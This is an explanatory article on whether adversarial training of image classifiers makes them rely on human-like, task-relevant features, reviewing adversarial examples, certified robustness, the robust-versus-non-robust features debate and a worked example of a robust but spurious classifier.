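# Local robustness and feature alignment: what robustness training does and does not fix in vision and non-vision models

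## What local robustness and feature alignment mean

A machine-learning model is locally robust at a given input if its answer stays the same when the input changes by a small amount. A model has feature alignment to the degree that its answers rest on features that determine the correct answer by the meaning of the task, such as the shape of the bird when the task is to recognise birds. Research on image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed list of categories, linked the two properties because classifiers trained for local robustness often seem to respond to more human-like features. Researchers dispute whether local robustness brings feature alignment with it, and the dispute now covers sound, gene expression, text, graphs and the board game Go as well as pictures.

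Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) reported the best-known failure of local robustness in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They took a photograph that GoogLeNet, an image classifier, labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence, and added a pattern that moved each colour value up or down by 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. The two pictures look the same to a person, but GoogLeNet labelled the altered one "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. Researchers call the added pattern an adversarial perturbation and the altered picture an adversarial example.

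The pattern looks like noise, but Goodfellow and colleagues computed it from the model's loss, a number that measures how far the model's output is from the correct label. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image gives, for each colour value, the direction of change that raises the loss. They kept only the sign of each entry and moved every value by the same amount ε in that direction:

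$$\eta = \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

where J is the loss, θ the model's parameters, x the image and y its correct label.

Goodfellow and colleagues used mostly arithmetic to explain why such small changes can have such large effects. Suppose a model scores an image by a weighted sum of its n values, and the weights have average size m. Changes of size ε that all push the score in the same direction shift it by εmn. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so at ε = 0.007 the score can move by about 1,050 times the average weight. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, and if the weights are equal in size, they typically shift the score by less than three times the size of one weight. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for roughly the same calculation to apply.

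### The definition

Let f be a classifier and x an input. Then f is locally robust at x, for a chosen norm and a perturbation budget ε, if

$$f(x+\delta) = f(x) \quad \text{for every } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\| \le \varepsilon$$

The inputs x + δ that meet the condition form a ball of radius ε around x. The norm, which is the rule for measuring the size of a change, matters as much as the budget. Under the l∞ norm, the size of δ is the largest change to any single value. Under the l2 norm, it is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so one large change can use as much of the budget as many small ones. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) note in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that an l2 budget of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by 255 brightness steps, or a thousand pixels by 8. A common l∞ budget for photographs, 4/255, allows every value in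 the image to change by 4 steps at once. Changing every value by that much in a 224 by 224 colour image gives an l2 distance of about 6.

Local robustness does not require the classifier to be correct. A classifier that labels every picture "panda" is locally robust at every input, for every norm and perturbation size. But any classifier that gives more than one answer must lack local robustness at some inputs. As a panda picture gradually changes into a gibbon picture, the label flips at some point, and an input just before that point is not locally robust. *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (2023) uses a similar argument to prove this for real-valued inputs, and concludes that robustness at selected points does not imply robustness at all points. In practice, a claim of local robustness therefore covers only a set of ordinary inputs and the small balls around them.

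### Adversarial training

The usual way to make a model locally robust is adversarial training. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote its objective as a minimum over a maximum:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}} \left[ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \right]$$

Here D is the distribution of inputs and labels, and L is the loss. The maximum represents an attacker, who searches the ball around a training input for the perturbation that gives the highest loss. The minimum represents the trainer, who adjusts the parameters to keep this worst-case loss low on average. Ordinary training has the same form without the maximum.

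Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network. The standard substitute is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly takes a small step that raises the loss and moves the result back into the ball if it has left. The trainer then updates the model on the perturbed input with its original label.

Goodfellow and colleagues described adversarial training as learning from a "heuristic labeler that copies labels from nearby points" instead of a human labeler. Copying labels is sound only if the correct answer is the same everywhere in the ball, which is surely true for a panda at ε = 0.007. This assumption becomes less reliable as the perturbation budget grows, and it can fail even for small changes in tasks where a single edit reverses the correct answer. Mądry and colleagues wanted the set of allowed perturbations to capture perceptual similarity. The l∞ ball is a convenient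 approximation, and they called fuller notions of similarity an important direction for research.

### Measured and proved robustness

Researchers usually report local robustness as robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried within the budget. One of the adversarially trained classifiers listed by Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, correctly classifies 71.0% of a sample of unaltered ImageNet photographs. Its accuracy falls to 46.5% under a hundred steps of PGD at an l∞ budget of 4/255, and to 42.2% under AutoAttack, a stronger test. Robust accuracy is therefore only an upper limit on accuracy under the strongest possible attack within the budget, and a better attack can lower it. As Cohen and colleagues recount, stronger attacks later broke many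 defences that had looked sound.

Certifying robustness means proving that no perturbation within a given budget changes the model's answer, rather than searching for one that does. Cohen and colleagues distinguish exact methods, which determine whether any perturbation within the budget changes the answer, from conservative methods, which either prove that none does or are inconclusive. Conservative methods may be inconclusive even when the model is robust, but they scale to larger networks.

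The simplest case is a linear classifier with two classes, which answers according to the sign of w·x + b. The l2 distance from x to the boundary between the classes is |w·x + b| / ‖w‖₂, and no smaller perturbation can change the answer. For networks of arbitrary shape, Cohen and colleagues analysed a technique called randomized smoothing. It builds a new classifier from an old one by adding random Gaussian noise to the input many times over and returning the answer that the old classifier gives most often. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the commonest answer has probability p_A and the runner-up has probability p_B, then the new classifier's answer is constant within the l2 radius

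$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is about 0.64. In practice one has to estimate the probabilities by sampling, so the guarantee holds with very high probability and not with certainty.

A certificate shows whether the answer is stable, but not what the answer depends on. If the linear classifier's weights were zero on every pixel of the bird and large on the sky behind it, the distance formula would certify its answers in the same way.

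### Useful features and robust features

To discuss what an answer depends on, one needs a definition of a feature. The one most used in this literature comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. A feature is any function that takes an input and returns a number. How furry an image looks is a feature in this sense, and so is a weighted sum of pixels that no person would think to compute. Write φ for a feature, and let the label y be +1 or −1. Ilyas and colleagues scale each feature to have mean zero and variance one, so that they can compare features fairly. A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if it correlates with the label:

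$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\,[\,y \cdot \varphi(x)\,] \ge \rho$$

It is γ-robustly useful, for some γ above zero, if the correlation survives the worst allowed perturbation of each input:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\,\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y \cdot \varphi(x+\delta)\,\right] \ge \gamma$$

where Δ(x) is the set of perturbations allowed at x, here the ball of radius ε. A useful, non-robust feature passes the first test and fails the second, whatever γ one picks. It helps on ordinary data, but an attacker can turn it against the correct label.

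For a feature that is a weighted sum of pixels with weights w, the second quantity is ρ − ε‖w‖₁, because the worst perturbation within an l∞ budget ε lowers y·φ by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. If a thousand pixels brighten and darken together from image to image with a standard deviation of 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1, their average, scaled to variance one, has weights that sum to 5. At ε = 4/255, a usefulness of 0.8 drops only to about 0.72. If the standard deviation is instead 0.01, the weights sum to 100 and usefulness drops from 0.8 to about −0.77, so the feature points to the wrong label. High contrast therefore makes a feature robust, whether its pixels lie on the bird or on the sky.

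Ordinary training rewards features only for their usefulness. Adversarial training also penalises reliance on features that an attacker can flip. Ilyas and colleagues argued that this penalty is how it produces robust models, and supported the claim with experiments on altered image datasets. They acknowledged that their formal definitions are looser than the intuition behind them, because a useful robust feature combined with useless noise can count as a useful non-robust one.

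Some adversarial examples may involve no useful feature. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, call these adversarial bugs and describe them as irregular blind spots of a particular trained model, with no counterpart in the data. If adversarial training works partly by removing blind spots, a model can gain some local robustness while still using the same features, so the gain alone would not show that its features had changed.

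### Proper features and spurious features

A feature's robustness is how stable it is under perturbation, which is separate from whether it is relevant to the task. A proper feature is one that the correct answer depends on because of what the task means. A spurious feature predicts the label in the training data but does not determine the correct answer. *Salient ImageNet* (2021) makes the same distinction for photographs, using the terms "core" and "spurious". Limbs are part of a dog, for example, whereas food, vases and flowers may only tend to appear alongside the object. The paper also gives a formal definition in terms of random variables, but notes that it is incomplete because other confounding factors may be at work.

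Feature alignment is the degree to which a model's answers rest on proper features. Wang (2023), in *On the Feature Alignment of Deep Vision Models*, gives the example of a classifier that learns to label a picture "cat". The classifier may rely on the cat's face and eyes or on the blanket and couch behind it, and a correct answer on the training picture does not reveal which. Wang formally defines a model as aligned if its list of important pixels is similar enough, on average, to that of an ideal human observer. For recognising cats, the features a competent person uses are nearly the same as the features that define the task. The two can differ in tasks where the right answer does not depend on anyone's perception, so "proper" here refers to the task, not the observer.

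Among features that predict the label, the two distinctions give four combinations:

| | Proper | Spurious |
|---|---|---|
| **Robust** | The shape of the bird | The background scene, such as open water behind a waterbird |
| **Not robust** | Fine detail of fur or plumage | A faint pixel pattern that happens to accompany the label |

A feature's place in the table depends on the perturbation budget and the task. Fine fur detail may be robust under a small budget but not under a larger one. Open water is a spurious feature for classifying birds but a legitimate one for classifying habitats.

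The lower two cells are also hard to tell apart in practice, since a pattern too faint for a person to notice may still come from the animal's coat. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) gives a reason to expect such cases. It argues that non-robust patterns are entangled with robust ones, and that a single robust feature may have many components that would each predict "dog" equally well. A model that uses one of those components relies on a fragile pattern that may still be part of how dogs look.

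Local robustness and feature alignment differ most clearly in the upper right cell. Turning open water into forest requires large changes to thousands of pixels, far outside any commonly used perturbation budget, so a classifier that relies only on the water can be very robust. Features other than backgrounds may also be robust but misaligned. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) argues that some data must contain predictive features that are too robust, meaning that they stay fixed under changes large enough to alter what a person sees.

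Relying on a spurious feature does no harm as long as the feature stays correlated with the label. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) describes most machine-learning work as assuming that all examples are drawn independently from one distribution. Under that assumption, water predicts waterbirds in the test data as it did in training. A distribution shift is a difference between the training data and the data a model is used on. If the same birds are photographed on land, a classifier that relies on water fails, even though nobody has attacked it and its predictions may still be stable within a small ball around each input. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi noted in 2022 that researchers had tended to study robustness to attacks and robustness to natural shifts separately, though a reliable model needs both.

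The idea that training for local robustness might also produce feature alignment goes back to early work on adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues took failures on these examples as a sign that classifiers do not learn "the true underlying concepts" that determine the correct label. If classifiers are fragile because they learn the wrong features, making them robust might lead them to learn the right ones. The LessWrong forum post *some thoughts on why adversarial training might be useful* suggests that a model that has learned to disregard high-frequency patterns can use more of its capacity to determine whether an image contains "dog features". Wang concludes more cautiously that robustness is necessary for feature alignment but probably not sufficient.

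Adversarial training moves a model from the lower row of the table to the upper one. It could well also move the model from the right-hand column to the left if faint patterns are most of what a standard model wrongly relies on, and the object's shape is the best evidence left once they are gone. Where the background predicts the label about as well as the shape does, a model could just as easily end up in the upper right.

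## The case that robustness brings a model's features closer to human ones

People don't change their minds about a photograph when each colour value moves by one or two steps, so a classifier that does change its answer must be using something that people do not. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) argued that adversarial training gives a model the same insensitivity people have, and that this should bring the model closer to human vision.

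Local robustness can be useful even without any claim about human vision. Where the correct answer is the same everywhere in the ball around an input, local robustness is a minimum requirement for a fully correct model, so a certificate has some value even if nobody expects an attack. The optimistic view goes further and holds that robustness makes a model's answers depend on features closer to the ones humans use.

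### How adversarial training can change a model's features

Tsipras and colleagues supported their argument with an artificial task in which one can calculate the effect of adversarial training. The label is +1 or −1. Each input has one strong feature, which equals the label 95% of the time, and d weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1 and a mean of η times the label.

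With 10,000 weak features and η = 0.04, each weak feature alone barely predicts the label, but their average has a mean of 0.04 in the direction of the label and a standard deviation of only 0.01. A classifier that uses the average is right more than 99.9% of the time, so ordinary training produces a classifier that relies on the average rather than the strong feature. If an attacker can move every feature by up to 0.08, the mean of the average shifts to 0.04 on the wrong side, and this classifier is wrong more than 99.9% of the time. The same attack only moves the strong feature from 1 to 0.92, which doesn't change its sign, so a classifier that relies on that sign keeps its accuracy of 95%.

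Tsipras and colleagues proved that ordinary training on this task gives a support vector machine, a common type of linear classifier, an accuracy above 99% on unaltered inputs and below 1% under attack. Adversarial training gives it 95% in both cases. Some loss of ordinary accuracy is unavoidable here, because any classifier that is 99% accurate on unaltered inputs is at most 19% accurate under attack.

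The task clearly shows robustness training moving a model from one set of features to another, but the theorem holds whether the strong feature is the shape of a bird or the water behind it.

### Two altered datasets

Ilyas and colleagues, from the same MIT group, looked for both robust and non-robust features in real photographs. Much of their work used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, such as dogs and trucks. In their first experiment, they tried to remove the non-robust features from the training images.

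They began by adversarially training a network with an l2 budget of 0.5, on a scale where each colour value runs from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, that budget moves each value by about 2.3 steps out of 255. The last layer of the network is a linear classifier, so they treated the activations just before it, g(x), as the features that the network uses. For each training image x, they took another training image at random and adjusted its pixels by gradient descent to solve

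$$\min_{x_r} \|g(x_r) - g(x)\|_2$$

The new image x_r kept the label of x. The starting image was chosen without regard to that label, so whatever remained of it should not help predict the label. In principle, only the features the robust network used would still be informative.

Ilyas and colleagues then trained a new network on these "robustified" images without adversarial examples and tested it on the original photographs. As a control, they repeated the procedure using features from a standard network.

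| Training method and images | Accuracy on unaltered test images | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary training, robustified images | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary training, images rebuilt from a standard network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

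Changing the images alone raised robust accuracy at the smaller budget from 4.5% to 48.2%. The result was similar when the new network had a different architecture, so the images did not merely encode the first network's weights. Robust accuracy still stayed well below what adversarial training achieved.

In the second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues trained a standard classifier and chose a target class for each image. They added a perturbation of at most 0.5 in l2 norm that made the classifier predict the target, then relabelled the image as the target, so the training labels looked wrong. The target was random in one version of the training set and always the next class in a fixed order in the other, where every dog was labelled "frog" but still looked like a dog. They trained new networks on these sets and tested them on unaltered, correctly labelled photographs.

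The networks reached 63.3% accuracy with random targets and 43.7% with the fixed order, compared with 10% for random guessing. On Restricted ImageNet, which groups part of ImageNet into nine broad animal classes, the figures were 87.9% and 64.4%. The fixed-order result is more striking because a network that had learned to associate the visible dog with its assigned label would classify real dogs as frogs and score close to zero. To score 43.7%, the network must have learned faint patterns of the frog class from the perturbations, and those patterns must also be present in real photographs of frogs.

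In *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, Goh (2019) broke CIFAR-10 images of trucks and frogs into simple linear components to see what such patterns look like, and measured how useful and robust each component was. Fine-grained components tended to be less useful and less robust, and no single component stood out as both useful and fragile. He could build a feature that was both by adding many weak components together, much as the classifier does in the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues. If this is typical, it helps explain why adversarial perturbations look like noise to people.

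The two experiments are good evidence that ordinary classifiers use predictive patterns that people do not notice, and that a robust network relies on them less. They are much weaker evidence that the features it still uses are the right ones. The robustified images preserve whatever the robust network used, so if it recognised ships by the sea, those images would still contain the sea.

### Gradients that look like objects

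Visual evidence did the most to make robust models seem human-like. Tsipras and colleagues computed the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel and displayed it as a picture. The picture looked like noise for standard networks, but for adversarially trained networks it followed edges and other parts of the image that a person would notice, even though the researchers had only rescaled and clipped the values for display. Researchers often call gradients that follow such features "perceptually aligned gradients".

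They also attacked the networks while allowing much larger perturbations than those used in training. The standard networks' adversarial examples still looked like noisy copies of the original photographs. The robust networks' examples took on visible characteristics of another class, and often looked like members of it. Tsipras and colleagues described the gradient experiments as "only exploratory".

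Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, examined the activations before the last layer, which they called the network's representation. They changed the pixels of one photograph until its representation nearly matched that of a second, unrelated photograph. The altered picture came to resemble the second photograph when they used a robust network, but often looked almost unchanged when they used a standard one.

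Adversarial training is meant to make small changes to an image ineffective, but it also changed how the robust network responded to changes much larger than those used in training. Local robustness alone does not require this. When Engstrom and colleagues limited how far the pixels could move, they could not closely match the second photograph's representation until the limit was far above the training budget. The method also produced recognisable pictures of objects from classes that the network had never seen.

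The same paper also reports altering different photographs and noise images to increase the value of a single component of the representation. In robust networks, this tended to produce the same recognisable concept from every starting image, whereas in standard networks the results usually looked meaningless.

Ilyas and colleagues explained the gradients mathematically in a simple case. Suppose the two classes are Gaussian clouds of points with means μ and −μ and the same covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much the data vary in each direction. The best ordinary classifier classifies a point x by the sign of xᵀΣ⁻¹μ, so its gradient points along Σ⁻¹μ. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to directions in which the data vary little, so a faint but consistent difference between the classes can dominate the gradient.

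Adversarial training with a small l2 budget leaves the mean as it was but replaces Σ with

$$\Sigma_r = \tfrac{1}{2}\Sigma + \tfrac{1}{\lambda} I + \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{\lambda}\Sigma + \tfrac{1}{4}\Sigma^2}$$

where I is the identity matrix and λ gets smaller as the budget grows. The added terms matter most in the directions of low variance, and so they reduce the influence of faint patterns.

For example, let the first coordinate have means of ±1 and a variance of 1, and the second have means of ±0.2 and a variance of 0.01. The second coordinate's signal is weaker but more reliable. The ordinary classifier's gradient is proportional to (1, 20), which is about 76 degrees from the line between the class means. With λ = 10 the angle falls to about 49 degrees, and with λ = 1 to about 14. In their general theorem, Ilyas and colleagues compare worst cases and show that the largest angle over all possible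 means can be smaller for the robust classifier than for the ordinary one.

For images, the line between the class means is the difference between the average pictures of the two classes. If real networks behave like this simple case, their gradients look like objects because they have turned towards this difference. This difference includes the objects' typical shapes, but also anything else that differs between the classes on average, such as background colour.

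### Use on other tasks

Features that capture something general about photographs should be useful for tasks the network was not trained on. *Transfer learning* tests this by training a network on one dataset and adapting it to another. *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020) compared robust and standard ImageNet networks on 12 classification tasks, and on finding objects and tracing their outlines. The robust networks consistently matched or beat the standard ones, even though they were less accurate on ImageNet itself.

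Style transfer, which repaints one picture in the style of another, gave a similar hint. It works well with an older network called VGG but fails with ResNets, a newer family of networks, unless they are adversarially trained. VGG's answers are not much more robust than an ordinary ResNet's, which seems to count against robustness as the explanation. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, therefore measured the robustness of individual layers. They found that the first few layers of VGG, which style transfer uses, were almost as robust as those of the adversarially trained ResNet. When they used one layer at a time, the more robust layers produced better results.

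These gains make it unlikely that adversarial training merely hides a network's weaknesses from attackers. They are weaker evidence about feature alignment, because features that detect grass, sky and water will be useful on many other photo datasets, including for classes where they are spurious.

### Bugs or features

The optimistic view depends on how much of a standard model's fragility comes from its features and how much from adversarial bugs, which training could remove without changing the features. In August 2019, the online journal *Distill* published several relevant comments on the work of Ilyas and colleagues.

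Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, questioned the experiment with random targets. If a robust feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, random relabelling removes its correlation with the label, but an attack that moves each image slightly towards its new label restores a small correlation, which a network could learn from. Goh trained a linear model using only ten robust features and reached 23.5% on the CIFAR-10 test set. He compared this with a total of 88%, which is the result for Restricted ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 result is 63.3%, so leakage could account for a larger share of the accuracy than his comparison implies. On the fixed-order dataset his model scored 6.8%, below chance, so leakage does not seem to explain the 43.7% reported for that dataset, which makes it better evidence than the 63.3%.

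*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) showed that a network can learn even when every training label is wrong and the images are unaltered. Engstrom and colleagues suggested an explanation in their reply to the comments. A moderately accurate model might call anything on a green background a frog. A second model trained on those mistaken labels would learn to associate green with frogs, and would then classify many real frogs correctly. They took this as a further example of a model learning useful features from labels that look wrong, though the feature here, a green background, is both visible and spurious.

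Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built adversarial examples that carry almost no useful features. An ordinary targeted attack follows the gradient that moves one network towards the wrong answer. Nakkiran added a second term that kept ten other networks, trained on the same task, close to the correct answer. The attack could then succeed only by exploiting something peculiar to the first network. With an l∞ budget of 8/255, it still fooled that network 98.6% of the time but fooled a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for the ordinary attack.

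He then repeated the fixed-order experiment with his own adversarial examples. The new network scored 2.5% on correctly labelled photographs, compared with 23.7% when he used the ordinary attack. It scored 75.9% when he shifted the test labels the same way as the training labels. It had learned, for example, to label images that look like dogs as frogs, because the perturbations contained no better signal to learn from.

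Nakkiran also showed that a network can be fragile even when the task has no fragile features. His images were entirely black or entirely white, apart from a little pixel noise, and 10% of the labels were wrong. A simple linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel on this task. A ResNet that had fitted nearly all the training labels, including the wrong ones, failed under changes of 0.01. The same network was robust if training stopped after one pass through the data.

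Engstrom and colleagues accepted these results but replied that they had claimed only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, so fixing bugs would not eliminate them all. They also pointed out that when Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the fixed-order dataset, the architectures that learned most from it were also those most often fooled by the original network's adversarial examples. Nakkiran's examples fit this pattern, since they do not transfer to other networks and networks do not learn from them.

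By 2026, researchers still did not know how common each kind of adversarial example is. Crawford and colleagues trained four more copies of a CIFAR-10 network from different random starting points and measured how much an attack on the original changed the copies' average output. They scaled the measure so that 1 is the typical difference in this output between two real images from the classes involved. A value close to 0 means that the attack barely changes the copies' output, which suggests a bug in the attacked network.

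For a standard network, 64.3% of successful attacks scored below 0.10 at an l∞ budget of 1/255, compared with 0.2% at 8/255. Bugs are thus common among the smallest successful attacks, while ordinary gradient attacks with larger budgets almost always manipulate features. The method assumes that separately trained copies of the network rely on much the same features. Crawford and colleagues also expect no sharp boundary between the two kinds of example.

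Their comparison of training methods is more directly relevant to feature alignment. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) trains a network to keep its loss low when its weights, rather than its inputs, change slightly. SAM raised robust accuracy from 66.5% to 79.1% against input perturbations of up to 1/255. But the average perturbation needed to manipulate the network's features was 0.38 in l2 norm after both SAM and ordinary training, compared with 1.61 after adversarial training. SAM therefore seems to have removed bugs but left the features about as fragile as before, whereas adversarial training also changed the features. This supports the optimistic view of adversarial training, though not of every method that raises robust accuracy.

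### Whether the features hold up under other kinds of training

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) objected in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* that Ilyas and colleagues had tested the usefulness of features only with supervised learning, where a network learns from labelled examples. They rebuilt the robustified dataset and its non-robust counterpart and added three kinds of training without labels. Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar representations to altered versions of the same image. Masked image modelling trains it to fill in hidden patches, and diffusion training teaches it to remove noise.

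After each kind of training, they fitted a linear classifier to the network's representation and measured its accuracy on ordinary test images. They divided this by the accuracy that the same kind of training achieved on ordinary images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio across the four kinds of training was 0.79 for the robustified images and 0.31 for the non-robust ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, a dataset with more classes, the ratio for the non-robust images was 0.65 under supervised learning and only 0.14 under diffusion training.

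Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts for one kind of training rather than real features of the images. This is a limited objection to Ilyas and colleagues, because a supervised classifier can still rely on a pattern that would be useless to a diffusion model. The non-robust features in the test also came from a supervised network, so other kinds of training may have their own fragile patterns. The finding mostly supports the optimistic view, because robust features are useful in a wider range of settings, as one would expect of features that people use. But background features would probably pass the same test, because a network has to represent the sky to fill in a missing patch of it.

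Li and colleagues also found, more damagingly, that networks trained on the robustified images showed little robustness under the other kinds of training. Even under supervised learning, robustness was limited when they tested it with AutoAttack. They questioned whether real datasets contain truly robust features. Crawford and colleagues later reproduced the weakness. Their network trained on robustified images had a robust accuracy of 42.2% at an l∞ budget of 3/255 but only 2.0% at 8/255, where an adversarially trained network reached 61.6%.

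Crawford and colleagues disagreed about the cause. They repeated the rebuilding procedure using the features of the network trained on robustified images. The new images looked like their random starting images, as they do when a standard network supplies the features. The network was apparently using fragile patterns again, even though its training images came from a robust network. Crawford and colleagues argue that a robust feature contains many fragile components that are useful by themselves, and that ordinary training can pick out any of them. If so, the robustified dataset never consisted only of robust features, and the gap in the table above does not show that robust features are insufficient. The choice of training images also would not determine which features a network uses.

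### What gradients can reveal about features

*Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), a survey of this research, pointed out that claims about the human alignment of robust vision models rested mostly on visualisations of their internal representations. A gradient picture is still informative. For a linear classifier, the gradient is the list of weights, so a gradient concentrated on a bird in the image means that the classifier relies on the bird. For a deep network, the gradient shows which pixels would affect the loss most if changed very slightly. Finding the largest values in the background is a good reason to suspect that the network uses a spurious feature.

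The absence of such values is less reassuring. Suppose a network counts water as evidence for "waterbird", but more water adds little once the picture contains plenty. In a photograph of a duck in the middle of a lake, small changes to the water would barely affect the score, so the gradient there would be close to zero. Replacing the lake with a forest could still change the network's prediction.

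Adversarial training could also produce human-looking gradients without human-like features. Nakkiran pictured the gradient as the sum of two parts, one that moves an image towards other natural-looking images and one that points away from them in a more or less random direction. If adversarial training mainly reduces the random part, the remaining gradient will look natural whatever features the network relies on. In Nakkiran's example, an attack turns a dog into a plane. Planes usually appear against a blue background, so the natural-looking part of the gradient may well make the picture bluer. A person would easily understand that change, even though a blue background does not make something a plane.

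Direct comparisons between models also suggest that the link is inconsistent. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found that vision models with more human-like representations were not always more robust to attacks. Some individual tests predicted robust accuracy well, especially those that measure whether a model prefers texture to shape. Preferring shape to texture is part of what people mean by human-like vision, but a model with that preference may still rely on the shape of the shoreline behind a bird rather than the shape of the bird. Checking this requires changing the shoreline while keeping the bird the same.

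## The case that local robustness constrains too little to decide which features are used

The objective of adversarial training depends only on the model's loss at points within ε of a training input. Sceptics of the link between robustness and feature alignment argue that many classifiers give the same stable answers in these small regions while relying on different evidence, and that the objective gives no advantage to the one that relies on the right evidence.

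### A robust classifier that relies on the background

A task with two features shows the problem. The label y is +1 or −1. The object feature is x₁ = y and the background feature is x₂ = 4y, so every training input is either (1, 4) or (−1, −4). The object determines the correct label. The background only happens to match the label in the training data, but its signal is four times as strong. The attacker can change each input by an l2 distance of at most 1.5.

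For a linear classifier whose weights w have length 1, y(w·x) is the distance from the input to the decision boundary, with a minus sign if the answer is wrong. The worst perturbation reduces this distance by 1.5, which leaves a robust margin of

$$m(w) = w_1 + 4w_2 - 1.5$$

A classifier that uses only the object has w = (1, 0) and a robust margin of 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. It is right on every unaltered input, but the attacker can move x₁ from 1 to −0.5 and flip the answer, so its robust accuracy is zero. The robust margin is largest when w points in the same direction as (1, 4), which gives w = (1, 4)/√17 and a robust margin of 4.12 − 1.5 = 2.62. The background supplies 16/17 of this classifier's score.

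Now reverse the background, so that x₂ = −4y, and leave the object alone. The score becomes

$$w \cdot x = \frac{y - 16y}{\sqrt{17}} \approx -3.64\,y$$

The classifier is wrong on every input, and no perturbation smaller than 3.64 changes its prediction. A robustness certificate computed at one of these inputs would be valid and would cover more than twice the perturbation budget used in training.

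If the object had a signal strength of 4 and the background had a signal strength of 1, the best classifier would have the same robust margin of 2.62 but would answer correctly after the reversal. The optimistic view's prediction would be correct in that case. The outcome depends on which feature is stronger in the data, and the training objective has no term that distinguishes the object from the background.

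Even more classifiers qualify if we require only perfect robust accuracy, not the largest margin. We can describe w by its angle from the object axis, where 0° means using only the object and 90° only the background. At a budget of 1.5, every angle from about 7° to 145° gives perfect robust accuracy, including those past 90°, where the weight on the object has the wrong sign. Only the classifiers between about 7° and 14°, roughly 5% of the range, still answer correctly when the background reverses.

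A constructed example shows that this can happen, but not how often. Moayeri and colleagues proved a more general theorem about robustness training and spurious features.

### Four things the objective leaves open

The table shows how the classifier with the largest robust margin behaves as an input moves away from the training input (1, 4). The correct answer is the sign of the object feature.

| Input (object, background) | Distance from (1, 4) | Correct answer | Classifier's score |
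|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 4) | 0 | +1 | 4.12 |
| (−0.5, 4) | 1.5 | −1 | 3.76 |
| (1, −1) | 5 | +1 | −0.73 |
| (1, −4) | 8 | +1 | −3.64 |

The top row already contains a robust but spurious feature, because the answer is correct and very stable but comes almost entirely from the background. Measuring robust accuracy on data like the training data would never reveal this.

The objective also does not constrain the classifier far from the training data. In this task, it constrains the classifier only inside two discs of radius 1.5, so a nonlinear classifier could assign any labels to the rest of the plane without changing its robust loss. The reversed input (1, −4) lies outside both discs. It is also only 2 away from (−1, −4), a training input with the opposite label, because distance in this space depends mostly on the background. Similarly, a photograph of a waterbird on land can share more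 pixels with photographs of landbirds than with those of other waterbirds.

The object at (−0.5, 4) is still inside the ball but now belongs to the other class. The classifier keeps its old answer, and adversarial training would penalise any other. This error, called over-invariance, matters most in tasks where one small edit reverses the correct answer.

The input (1, −1) represents a change that keeps the meaning but falls outside the ball, such as new lighting that alters the background while the object stays the same. Such changes are common in real photographs. Dimming a picture by a fifth lowers a pixel of brightness 200 by 40 steps, ten times the common l∞ budget of 4/255. Rotating the picture by a few degrees, or photographing the object from a new viewpoint, can change pixels along every sharp edge by more than that. People still see the same object, but local robustness does not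 determine whether the classifier's answer stays the same.

### Local and global robustness

One might hope to close these gaps by demanding robustness at every possible input. Izza and Marques-Silva, in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, define global robustness in this way:

$$f(x) = f(v) \quad \text{for all inputs } x, v \text{ with } \|x - v\| \le \varepsilon$$

With real-valued inputs, a classifier can be globally robust only if it gives every input the same answer. The reason is the same as for the panda picture that gradually changes into a gibbon. In the two-feature task, the two training inputs are 8.25 apart, so six steps of at most 1.5 connect them. A globally robust classifier would keep its answer at each step and therefore give both inputs the same answer. This argument also holds for a smaller ε, with more steps.

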